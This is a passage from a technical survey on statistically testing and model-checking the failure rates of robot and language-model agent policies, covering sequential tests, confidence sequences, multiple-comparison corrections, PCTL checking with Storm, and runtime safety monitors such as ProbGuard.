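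Okamoto's interval is safe but wasteful. To estimate a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, it needs

k ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs.

The Clopper-Pearson method needs at most 9,701 runs, a maximum reached when half of them fail. For a failure rate near 3%, about 1,200 runs would be enough. The tester doesn't know the rate in advance, so Budde and colleagues suggest using part of the permitted error on a first batch of runs to get a rough interval for it. The tester then calculates how many more runs would be enough for any rate in that interval.

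The acceptance plans above are a one-sided version of Clopper-Pearson. A policy passes the 521-run plan exactly when the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is at most 3%. After 99 runs without a failure, that limit is 2.98%.

Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods in existing statistical model checkers. When the user sets the number of runs, five of eight tools use a sound method, and three of them use Okamoto's method. When the user specifies a precision and the tool decides when to stop, only two of ten are sound, and both use Okamoto's method. A tester who relies on such a tool should check which interval it reports. Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, MODES, to prefer sound methods.

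Requirements on averages, such as a limit on the mean length of a patrol, need a different confidence interval, and no method is sound unless the tester knows the largest value a run can produce. In one example, a large value occurs once in 1,000 runs on average. The usual 95% normal confidence interval, calculated from 500 runs, contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, because most samples did not include the large value.

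If the values have a known maximum, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the observed distribution can be from the true one. Suppose the robot's battery limits every patrol to 600 minutes, and all 500 simulated patrols take 60 minutes. Under the inequality, up to 6.1% of patrols could take a different amount of time. The mean could then be anywhere from 56 minutes, if those patrols all ended immediately, to 93 minutes, if they all lasted 600. The simpler Hoeffding inequality, which generalizes Okamoto's bound, gives an interval twice as wide, from 24 to 96 minutes.

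### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In a sequential test, testers check the evidence after every run and stop when it is strong enough to decide pass or fail. If a robot fails eight of its first 20 runs, they don't need another 501 to decide. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces this approach to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it for quality control.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares how well two specific failure rates explain the results. To compare 1% with 3%, the tester keeps a score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099, because failures are three times as likely at 3%. Each successful run subtracts ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204, because success is slightly more likely at 1%. With both error probabilities set at 5%, the tester accepts the robot when the score falls to −ln(0.95/0.05) = −2.944 and rejects it when the score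 rises to +2.944.

A robot that never fails passes after 145 runs, when its score reaches the lower boundary. Each failure cancels about 54 successes, so a robot that fails once needs 199 successes to pass. To be rejected early, a robot must fail three times in its first 20 runs or four times in its first 75.

Wald's approximate formulas give an average of about 290 runs for a robot with a 1% failure rate and 200 for one with a 3% rate, compared with 521 for the fixed plan. The true averages are somewhat higher, because a failure can push the score well past the upper boundary. If the true rate is either 1% or 3%, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average.

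Statisticians call the range of rates between 1% and 3% an indifference region, where the test may give either verdict. A robot with a rate of about 1.8% is accepted roughly half the time and takes the longest to judge, at nearly 400 runs on average. An individual test can take much longer, so testers often set a maximum number of runs. This limit slightly changes the error probabilities unless the test design accounts for it.

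When testing can stop early, the order of the scenarios also matters. If the tester starts with the easiest pallet layouts, the robot may pass before it reaches a hard one. *Knowing When to Stop* therefore lists random ordering as one of the assumptions for applying early stopping to language models.

### Checking an ordinary interval repeatedly

If a tester recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each run and stops once it falls below the limit, each recalculation gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

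Suppose a tester accepts a robot if it has no failures after 99 runs, at most one after 157, at most two after 208, or at most three after 257. Used alone, each rule would pass a robot whose failure rate is at the 3% limit less than 5% of the time. A tester who applies all four in turn, and stops at the first pass, will accept such a robot 10.6% of the time. Adding more checks raises this figure.

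Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe how repeated checking makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. An average of random results keeps fluctuating as data accumulate. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the size of these fluctuations, implies that the average will differ from the true rate by more than an ordinary interval's margin infinitely often. A tester who keeps checking indefinitely is therefore certain to find an interval that excludes the true rate. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work on statistical model checking for systems with choices reused its whole error allowance at every check, which invalidated the proofs of correctness.

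#### Intervals that stay valid

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. This guarantee holds even if the tester checks the intervals after each run, stops at any time for any reason, or adds more runs later. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives a common construction based on betting. To test whether the robot's failure rate is 3%, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if the rate really were 3%. Suppose the gambler's money grows by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 2%, after each success, and falls to a third after each failure. At a 3% failure rate the bet is fair, since

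0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

At higher failure rates the gambler loses money on average. When the gambler can't expect to gain, the probability that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore accept the robot if the gambler reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of false acceptance, no matter how many times anyone checked. Testing every possible failure rate this way, and keeping those against which the gambler has not reached $20, gives a confidence sequence.

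With these bets, a robot that never fails passes after 147 runs, compared with 99 for the fixed plan. The extra 48 runs are needed because the test can continue after a failure. The bets can also change during the test, as long as the gambler chooses each one before seeing the result. If the number of runs is limited, *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) adapts the betting strategy to that limit, because methods that stay valid however long the test runs tend to be too conservative in a short test.

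Kueffner and colleagues used confidence sequences in a tool that learns a system's transition probabilities from samples. The tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tools, though part of this gain came from other improvements, such as combining sampling with the calculation of the final probability. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with predictions that help choose the next benchmark question, so testers can stop once the score is precise enough.

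*Knowing When to Stop* instead favors Bayesian methods, which combine the results with a prior belief about the failure rate. The resulting probabilities depend on that prior but not on why the tester stopped. They don't cap how often the procedure will pass a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, so an owner who needs such a cap has to calculate it separately.

### Comparing two versions

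When a developer updates the robot, the owner may ask whether the new version is better or worse than the old one. This takes more runs than testing against a fixed limit, because both failure rates are uncertain. A standard formula, which Bhardwaj applies to agents, gives the number of runs needed for each version:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and z is 1.645 for an error probability of 5%. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 3%, with both error probabilities at 5%, takes about 1,055 runs of each version. The total is roughly four times that of the fixed 521-run plan. Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce this number.

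Robotics researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials per policy because someone has to reset the equipment by hand. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential comparison designed for such small samples. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and a tolerable chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP divides that chance evenly among the possible stopping points. For each point, it calculates which combinations of successes should stop the test, making the set as large as the error allowance permits. The calculation is based on the hardest cases, in which both policies have the same success rate. STEP does all this before any trials, so during testing the evaluator only has to look up whether the results so far should stop the test.

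In one experiment, a robot folded a towel using two policies from the same training run. In 50 trials each, the earlier policy succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. STEP would have detected the improvement after 19 trials of each. Setting the maximum at 500 trials instead of 50 would have delayed the decision by only four trials.

Smaller differences were much harder to detect. When Snyder and colleagues tested one policy in two settings, it succeeded in 59% of 100 trials in one and 68% in the other, and no method could determine whether the difference was real. If those were the true rates, a reliable answer would have required allowing up to about 500 trials. In simulations, they also applied a standard fixed-size test after every trial, and its error rate exceeded the permitted level, as expected with repeated checking.

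STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. The largest saving came from three simulated tasks, where it needed a total of 392 trials of each policy, compared with 554 and 578 for the other methods. STEP did especially well on a block-stacking task where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. It needed 225 trials, while the other methods needed 329 and 417. This result is encouraging for safety tests, which also deal with rates near zero.

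#### Using partial credit

A pass-or-fail result treats a robot that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a method called N-SCORE that can use any score between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error. If the new policy always scored 0.8 and the old one 0.5, and ξ stayed at 0.5, the evidence would grow by 15% each time and reach 20 after 22 pairs. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as it learns how the scores vary.

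Snyder and colleagues reanalyzed data from a study that compared a robot policy pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one task each. They had up to 200 simulated trials of each policy per task:

| Task | Trials of each policy with pass or fail (STEP) | Trials of each policy with partial credit (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit | 40 | 10 |
| Separating fruit | 77 | 18 |
| Emptying out vegetables | 154 | 38 |
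| Putting away a container | 169 | 33 |
| Turning an object upside down | undecided | undecided |

Partial credit reduced the total number of trials across both policies and all five tasks from 1,280 to 598. A fixed-size test would have used 2,000. On real robots the saving was smaller, from 376 trials to 286. When N-SCORE had only pass-or-fail results, it was slower than STEP.

With partial credit, a test also measures average performance rather than how often the policy fails. Suppose a new version of the patrol robot always reaches 19 of its 20 checkpoints, while the old one reaches all 20 on 90% of nights and only half of them on the rest. Both average 95%, but the new version misses a checkpoint every night. Graded scores are good for deciding which version to develop further, but checking a limit on missed checkpoints still requires counting the nights with a miss.

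### Regression tests for language-model agents

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay software tests agents for regressions, which are declines in performance after a change. To test an agent against a required success rate, it calculates a 95% interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For example, if the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs (90%) gets an inconclusive result because its interval extends below 85%.

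In Bhardwaj's example, the same 90% success rate over 200 runs is enough to pass. But AgentAssay's default is the Wilson interval, which Budde and colleagues classify as unsound. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for 180 successes in 200 runs is just under 85%, so a tester using that interval would still call the result inconclusive.

AgentAssay declares a regression only if the decline is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the user chooses. For a pass, the test must find no decline and must have had enough runs to be likely to detect one of the chosen size. The second condition is needed because a test with very few runs would hardly ever find a decline.

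Bhardwaj compared several forms of the test on four models and three kinds of task, such as customer support. Wald's sequential test used 22 runs, compared with 100 for the fixed plan. A third version summarized each run by features such as the number of tokens and the sequence of steps. It detected changes in 86% of cases, while the pass-or-fail tests detected none.

The comparison is less impressive than these figures suggest. Every run passed, so there was no decline in the success rate to detect, and the sequential test always stopped at the same early point. The 86% measures sensitivity to changes in behavior, and those changes may be harmless. Bhardwaj had not yet reported tests with deliberately introduced regressions. AgentAssay's most economical version reached verdicts by analyzing stored runs, with no new ones, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression in a new version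 of an agent generally requires running it.

Even a reliable regression test can allow a slow decline. If each update may raise the failure rate by up to half a percentage point, a robot that starts at 1% could reach 3.5% after five updates without failing any comparison. Testing each version against both the previous version and the original 3% limit prevents this.

### Testing many requirements

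Suppose the robot has 20 requirements, and a separate test of each has a 5% chance of false acceptance and a 5% chance of false rejection. How these errors accumulate depends on how the owner uses the results.

If the robot must pass all 20 tests, the chance of accepting a robot that violates a requirement is still at most 5%, because it has to pass the test for that requirement. The tester doesn't need to correct for false acceptance. But if the tests are independent, a robot that only just qualifies on every requirement has a 64% chance of failing at least one test, so the tester should reduce the chance of false rejection in each test, usually by adding runs.

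If the owner instead publishes a list of the requirements the robot passed, a robot that narrowly misses all 20 requirements has a 64% chance of getting at least one false entry on the list. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests, so each may have only a 0.25% chance of false acceptance. For a 3% limit on the failure rate, the test that allows no failures then needs 197 runs instead of 99. The number of runs only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

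Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and can approve more requirements. For each requirement, the tester calculates a p-value, which is the chance of results at least this good if the robot were exactly at the limit. With m requirements and a total permitted error of α, the tester compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, approving requirements until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Suppose three requirements have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and α is 0.05. Bonferroni's correction approves only the first, because its threshold is 0.0167 for every requirement. Holm's correction approves all three, because its thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

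The STEP experiment with three simulated tasks used a Bonferroni correction, allowing a 1% error rate for each task to keep the overall rate within 3%. Since the claim was that one policy was better on all three tasks, allowing 3% for each would have kept the overall rate within the same limit.

Repeated attempts at a single requirement need a correction too. If a developer keeps resubmitting a robot that is at the 3% limit, it has a 4.9% chance of passing each 99-run test, so it will probably pass at least once in 14 attempts. The owner can prevent this by allowing a 2.5% chance of false acceptance on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then requires 122 runs without a failure, and each later attempt requires about 23 more than the one before.

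#### Ranking several policies

Ranking seven policies involves 21 pairwise comparisons, and ranking 20 involves 190. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among all the pairs, so each comparison gets a tiny share. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving each settled pair's share to the pairs that remain. The method runs more trials of the policies in unresolved pairs and can report a partial ranking at any time. It can also use simulations to guess which pairs will be easy and settle those first. A bad guess may waste trials, but it doesn't make a wrong ranking more likely.

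AnyRank needed about half as many trials as Bonferroni to fully rank four policies from RoboArena, a public robotics benchmark. Simulations that predicted the real ranking well helped less, reducing the number of trials in a towel-folding task from 204 to 195.

RoboArena's leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each policy's strength from people's preferences between pairs. The model always ranks every policy, even when the evidence is weak. With seven policies and 5,106 trials, AnyRank identified the worst two but could not rank the other five. The Bradley-Terry methods ranked all seven, and their rankings changed as more data arrived. A buyer who picked the top policy from such a leaderboard could be choosing mainly by luck.

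#### Choosing among candidate updates

Some AI programs improve themselves by generating several modified copies, testing them and keeping one. With enough copies, at least one will probably look better by chance. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BranchCert, a test that compares all the copies with the current program on the same fixed set of tasks. It can require a gain on some tasks and no loss on others. The test either accepts a copy, reports that none is good enough or ends undecided when its budget runs out. BranchCert divides the permitted error among the copies and across rounds, so that the chance of any wrong verdict stays below the chosen limit however many rounds there are.

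BranchCert saves runs by reusing the current program's results in every comparison. It can also use results from earlier rounds to predict the new ones, and then test only the errors in those predictions. Poor predictions require extra runs but don't weaken the guarantee. In six experiments in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, the version with predictions needed 19.4% of the possible results on average and made no wrong decisions. A version that assumed the best and worst possible values for every missing result needed 39.9%.

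BranchCert records one result for each program on each task, and this guarantee covers only its decision about that table of results. If a copy of a randomized policy passes a task by luck, the pass stays in the table, so even a complete table can favor a copy whose failure rate is no lower. To find out whether the chosen copy fails less often, a tester has to run it again with fresh seeds.

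## Computing probabilities with model checking

Running a policy repeatedly gives an estimate of its failure rate, with a margin of error. Probabilistic model checking computes the rate from a mathematical model of the policy and its environment, so it also accounts for runs too rare to turn up in a practical number of tests. But someone has to build the model, and errors in it can make the computed rate wrong.

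### Markov models and PCTL

A Markov decision process, the kind of model designers use to compute shields, has a finite set of states and gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that matter for a requirement.

The model does not specify which action to take. Adding a policy that does produces a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there.

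Testers usually write requirements on such models in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. An example comes from Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*:

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal).

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must have a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching its goal without colliding on the way. A robot that stands still forever never collides, but it fails this requirement because it never reaches the goal.

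Another common operator is ◇, which means "eventually". The formula P≤0.03(◇ missed) holds if the probability of ever missing a checkpoint is at most 3%. Replacing ◇ with ◇≤100 counts only the first 100 steps. Belzner and Wirsing attach a required confidence level to each formula because they estimate probabilities from sampled runs. An exact calculation on a known model doesn't need a confidence level.

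### Following every action the policy may take

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes how to check a trained randomized policy with Storm, a widely used model checker. The software starts at the initial state and looks up the policy's probability for each action. It keeps every action with a probability above zero, adds the states those actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

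The software then combines the policy's probabilities, π(a | s), with those of the model:

P(s → s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all actions. In their example, an agent at position A moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to position B with probability 0.2. This contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of going from A to B. If another action could also lead from A to B, its share would be added to the 0.06. Storm receives the finished Markov chain and computes the probability of whatever the formula describes. Because the method needs only the policy's action probabilities in each state, it works for neural networks of any size.

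The same steps work by hand for a very small model. Suppose the patrol robot has visited every checkpoint but the last and is at a junction. It takes the left aisle with probability 0.8 and the right aisle with probability 0.2. A pallet blocks the left aisle 20% of the time, and the robot then returns to the junction and chooses again at random. The right aisle is narrow, and 10% of the time the robot gets stuck there and misses the checkpoint.

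| From the junction to | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The last checkpoint | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.82 |
| The junction again | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Stuck in the right aisle | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |

Let x be the probability that the robot eventually gets stuck. It either gets stuck on this attempt or returns to the junction, where its chance of getting stuck is x again. Therefore

x = 0.02 + 0.16x, which gives x = 0.02 / 0.84, or about 2.4%.

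The robot meets the 3% limit. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and Storm solves them all together.

### Why checking the likeliest action is not enough

The earlier tool *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connected Storm to reinforcement learning, but for a randomized policy it followed only the most likely action in each state. At the junction, the robot would always take the left aisle and never get stuck, so the calculation would return zero instead of 2.4%.

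Gross and Spieker compared the shortcut with their full method on policies trained for three simple games. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Computed probability | Likeliest action only | Every possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 seconds) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 seconds) |
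| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 seconds) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 seconds) |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 seconds) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 seconds) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 for a policy that is certain to collide. The difference is probably so large because the question has no time limit. Small risks accumulate over steps just as they do over repeated attempts, so a policy with one chance in 10,000 of colliding at each step has a 99.995% chance of colliding within 100,000 steps. More generally, if a finite Markov chain can reach failure from every state it visits, it will eventually fail with probability 1, however small the risk at each step. This does not apply to the patrol robot, because its run ends when it reaches the checkpoint.

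A collision probability of 1.0 doesn't mean that a collision will happen soon. The Crazy Climber agent climbed about 76 levels per episode on average toward the end of its training. Without a time limit, a policy that fails once a century can get the same failure probability as one that fails every evening, so an owner who cares about one night or one year should put that time limit into the formula.

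In Avoidance, the full method took 1,325 seconds, almost 900 times as long as the shortcut. Both gave the same answer, but nobody could have known they would without running the full method. Storm's calculations took a negligible part of the full method's time. Gross and Spieker built the whole model without a policy in two seconds, so most of the time probably went on querying the neural network and combining the probabilities.

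Without a policy, Storm computes Pmax, the highest probability that any choice of actions could produce. For a collision in Avoidance, Pmax is 1.0, so a bad enough policy would always collide. Pmax does not measure how often the trained policy collides.

### Neural policies over continuous states

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) handle continuous states, such as positions and speeds, by dividing them into regions. For each region, they use optimization to bound the probability that the neural network gives to each action. If the bounds are too far apart to be useful, they split the region and try again.

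The result is an interval Markov decision process, which has a range in place of each exact probability. The software computes the highest failure probability these ranges allow. Suppose a robot in a certain region accelerates into a wall with probability between 0.05 and 0.10 at each step, and otherwise stays in the region. The upper bound on its failure probability over two steps is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the true probability per step is 0.05 everywhere the robot goes, its actual failure probability over two steps is only 9.75%.

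Bacci and Parker prove that, if the model of the environment is correct, the true probability of failure within k steps from any permitted starting state is no higher than the computed bound. A low bound therefore shows that the policy is safe over those k steps, but a high bound may just mean that the regions are too coarse.

In one experiment, an agent with a paddle had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The bound on the probability of failure was 63% with rectangular regions and a time-saving shortcut, and zero with eight-sided regions. In another experiment, a car had to go seven steps without hitting the car ahead, and the bound ranged from 3.1% to 62% depending on the settings. The tightest bound took about two and a half hours to compute, and the loosest took 29 minutes.

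The horizons were short because Bacci and Parker stopped any calculation that exceeded three hours. For balancing a pole, they reached only six steps, with a bound of 5.7%. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and Gross and Spieker point out that such methods scale poorly to larger networks.

### Certificates from sampled transitions

Sometimes nobody has equations for the system, only recordings of how it moves from one state to the next. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID*, present software that estimates a system's average behavior from such recordings and then searches for a barrier certificate. This is a function B that assigns each state a danger score of zero or more and meets three conditions:

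- B is at most η in every permitted starting state.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

If such a function exists, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least 1 − (η + cT). The argument is similar to the one behind the betting test for failure rates. The score starts at η or below and can rise by at most cT on average over T steps, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it reaches 1 within T steps is at most η + cT.

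In a simple example with one variable, LUCID found a certificate with η = 0.006 and c = 0.004. Over 15 steps, this guarantees safety with a probability of at least 1 − (0.006 + 15 × 0.004), or about 93%. Because the formula subtracts c at every step, the same certificate guarantees nothing over 249 or more steps, even if the system remains just as safe.

The certified probabilities were much lower on harder problems. Over five steps, LUCID certified safety probabilities of 63% and 52% for two nonlinear systems, and 54% for a car steered by a neural network while overtaking another. In simulations from selected starting points, the estimated probabilities were 95% to 100%. Part of the gap is because a certificate has to cover every starting state in a region, including any the simulations missed. Casablanca and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is also conservative.

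These certificates apply to the behavior LUCID estimated from samples, which may differ from the real system's behavior. LUCID can add a margin for this error, but the published benchmarks did not include one. The software also assumes that the policy is a fixed function of the state and that any randomness comes from outside noise. A tester with a randomized policy would have to treat the policy's random draws as part of that noise.

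### Adding an opponent

A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process to two or more decision makers. In the simplest version, the policy, the opponent or chance determines the next move, depending on the current state. A model checker for games, such as PRISM-games, computes the probability of success that one side can guarantee whatever the other does.

A tester's problem is easier because the robot's policy is already fixed. The tester can multiply the robot's probabilities into the model as before and leave only the burglars' choices open. This turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process, and Pmax is the probability of a successful break-in when the burglars play their best response.

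But Pmax assumes that the decision maker can see the current state. In the earlier example, a guard tosses a coin to choose between two gates. If the model tosses the coin first and stores the result in the state, the burglars can see it and go to the unguarded gate, so Pmax is 1. If the burglars choose before the toss, Pmax is 1/2, even though the guard behaves identically in both models. If the burglars have a lookout who identifies the guarded gate correctly 80% of the time, the correct probability is 0.8, which neither model gives.

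Letting the opponent see everything is pessimistic but safe, because burglars with less information can't do better. If Pmax for entering the forklift bay is zero in such a model, no burglar can make the robot enter the bay, whatever they observe. For break-ins, however, the model leaves out the value of being unpredictable, because neither side can gain by randomizing when they take turns and see everything. A program that searches such a game for the best policy can therefore return a fixed patrol schedule, which real burglars would learn.

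To measure the value of secrecy, the tester has to hide the robot's draw from the burglars in the model. Moving the draw after the burglars' choice is enough if they commit to a plan before seeing anything. If they gather clues during the night, the tester needs a partially observable Markov decision process, which also specifies what the decision maker sees in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Storm supports these models. They are much harder to solve, and no algorithm can compute Pmax for all of them when the horizon is unlimited.

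### Wrong models, memory and too many states

The patrol robot's 2.4% probability of missing the checkpoint assumes that it gets stuck in the right aisle 10% of the time. Suppose the tester got that 10% by sending the robot down the aisle 40 times, and it got stuck four times. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for getting stuck runs from 2.8% to 23.7%, so the probability of missing the checkpoint could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.6%. The tester can't tell from these data whether the robot meets the 3% limit, even though the calculation is exact. Storm also lets the tester put the whole interval into the model, which at least makes this uncertainty visible.

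The model also assumes that each return to the junction is a fresh start. A real pallet would probably still be there on the second attempt. If a pallet blocks the left aisle all night on 20% of nights, the robot will keep backing out on those nights until it draws the right aisle, where it gets stuck 10% of the time. On the other nights it gets stuck with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The overall probability is

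0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.6%,

which breaks the limit. None of the individual probabilities has changed. The first model was wrong because it forgot the pallet.

The remedy is to add the missing fact to the state, so that "at the junction with the aisle blocked" and "at the junction with the aisle clear" become separate states. The same approach works for a policy with memory, such as a robot that never repeats the previous night's route. Gross and Spieker's method requires a policy that chooses based on the current state alone, so the state has to include the previous route.

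Each fact added this way multiplies the number of states. Recording which of 20 checkpoints the robot has visited multiplies it by 2²⁰, or about a million. With 1,000 possible positions, the model would have about a billion states. At the pace of the Avoidance experiment, roughly 12 states a second, building the chain would take almost three years. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) covers a medical model small enough to check in full, and warns that full checking becomes intractable in larger environments.

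Building only the states that the policy can reach often helps with deterministic policies, but much less with randomized ones. In all of Gross and Spieker's experiments, the randomized policy's chain had exactly as many states as the complete model. A typical neural network gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the policy can still reach every state. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero may shrink the model, and it also removes unwanted rare actions.

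### Attempts with language-model agents

Bhardwaj considers this kind of model infeasible for language-model agents because natural language gives them an effectively infinite number of states. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study that treats safety as a probability and none that applies PCTL checking to agents' plans. Researchers who tried related approaches had to leave out much of what the agent does.

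One approach is to remove the model's randomness. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had five small open models play simple games. Their software described each state in words, asked the model for an action and built a Markov chain for the model checker Storm. The program running the models didn't provide word probabilities, so they fixed the seeds to make each prompt always get the same answer. The results therefore apply to one deterministic version of each model.

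In a game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, four of the models fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of zero, but it never got across the lake. It could reach only four squares, and crossing takes at least seven. A requirement such as "avoid the water until you reach the goal" would have exposed this.

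Another approach keeps the randomness but shortens the text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, in which each state is the text so far and each transition adds a token. The software follows the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 80%, or their number reaches a maximum. It puts all the others into a single "rest" state and does not explore further from there.

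Most of LLMChecker's tests covered only the next five tokens. For the prompt "The player won because", it computed a 3.65% probability that Mistral-7B would produce text leaning toward male terms. The computation used about 255,000 states and took 13 hours. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Up to two thirds of the probability may therefore be in the "rest" state, so 3.65% is a lower bound and the true figure could be far higher.

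A more practical approach for whole agents is to ignore the text and model only a few facts about the situation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) has experts choose yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the software estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded transitions that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives an estimated probability of 16.85%.

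ProbGuard uses this chain while the agent is working. It computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if that probability is too low. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with prompting. In driving simulations, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting with no false alarms.

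The choice of facts determines which dangers the chain can represent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a rule that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A chain that records only the stove and the room is in the same state whether the robot left ten seconds or ten minutes ago, so the experts must also include the time.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) replaces the experts with an algorithm that groups similar steps into states. It also tests whether adding the previous state to the current one improves predictions, which would mean the simple chain leaves out relevant memory. On seven sets of controlled traces, the chain's predictions of how often agents would succeed within a given number of steps were within 5.3 percentage points of the results on held-out traces. The method has not yet been tested on raw traces from standard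 agent benchmarks.

Chains learned from recordings are poorly suited to hard constraints because they can't establish whether an unrecorded failure is possible. If the software gives unobserved transitions a probability of zero, it rules out every failure that hasn't happened yet. To avoid this, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one imaginary observation of each possible transition. With eight states besides success and failure, a state that occurred 100 times without leading directly to failure then gets a 1/110 (0.9%) probability of doing so, whether or not that transition can happen.

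In Gross's 2026 paper, a language model writes the numerical weights of a small neural network, and Storm checks that network, so the language model itself does not need to be modeled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote weights for three simple environments, and all 18 resulting policies achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt.

In a separate test that required keeping a fuel reserve, one policy, after being corrected with a list of optimal actions, agreed with the list in 98.4% of states. It still violated the requirement because it took wrong actions in a few critical states. The language model repaired the policy in one round after receiving Storm's results. However, these networks always take the action with the highest score, so burglars could learn their routes.

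## Finding and bounding rare failures

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its patrol robots enter the forklift bay on fewer than one night in a billion. Even at that rate, if 10,000 warehouses each used one robot every night for 30 years, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one robot entering the bay. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit takes about three billion runs without a failure. At one run per night, a single robot would need more than eight million years to complete them.

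### Why testing alone falls short

In 1993, two papers argued that testing can't establish reliability this high. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure at that rate.

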